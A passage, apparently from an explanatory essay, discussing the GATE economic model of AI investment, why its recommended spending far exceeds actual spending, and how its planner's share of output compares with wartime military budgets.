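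That is still many times what the world spends on AI. The model's developers suggest that the gap may exist because investors expect regulation or heavy taxes, physical work is costly to automate, or people are slow to believe in drastic change. They also admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. It gives little attention to how slowly businesses adopt new technology, and it leaves out the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers object that the model is too conservative, because it does not let AI improve its own software explosively unless the wider economy also grows rapidly.

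Potlogea and Ho cannot say which explanation accounts for most of the gap. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they note that the harms from AI weigh against this. The evidence is weak because investors, though they can make mistakes, have strong reasons to look for profits on this scale, and because the model's growth forecast is already implausible.

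GATE is more useful for comparing the reasons to spend. Its planner faces no rival or threat, yet puts 15 to 24 percent of output into AI, at least the share that the United States spent on its military at the height of the Korean War. If leaders came to believe even part of this result, they might raise spending far above Cold War levels in the hope of making their countries richer. Despite expecting enormous returns, the planner stays well below the American wartime peak of 43 percent because people also want to consume in the meantime.

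GATE's planner, however, can draw on the whole world's output. Its $25 trillion program would have taken more than 80 percent of American GDP in 2025, so no country could have paid for it alone.
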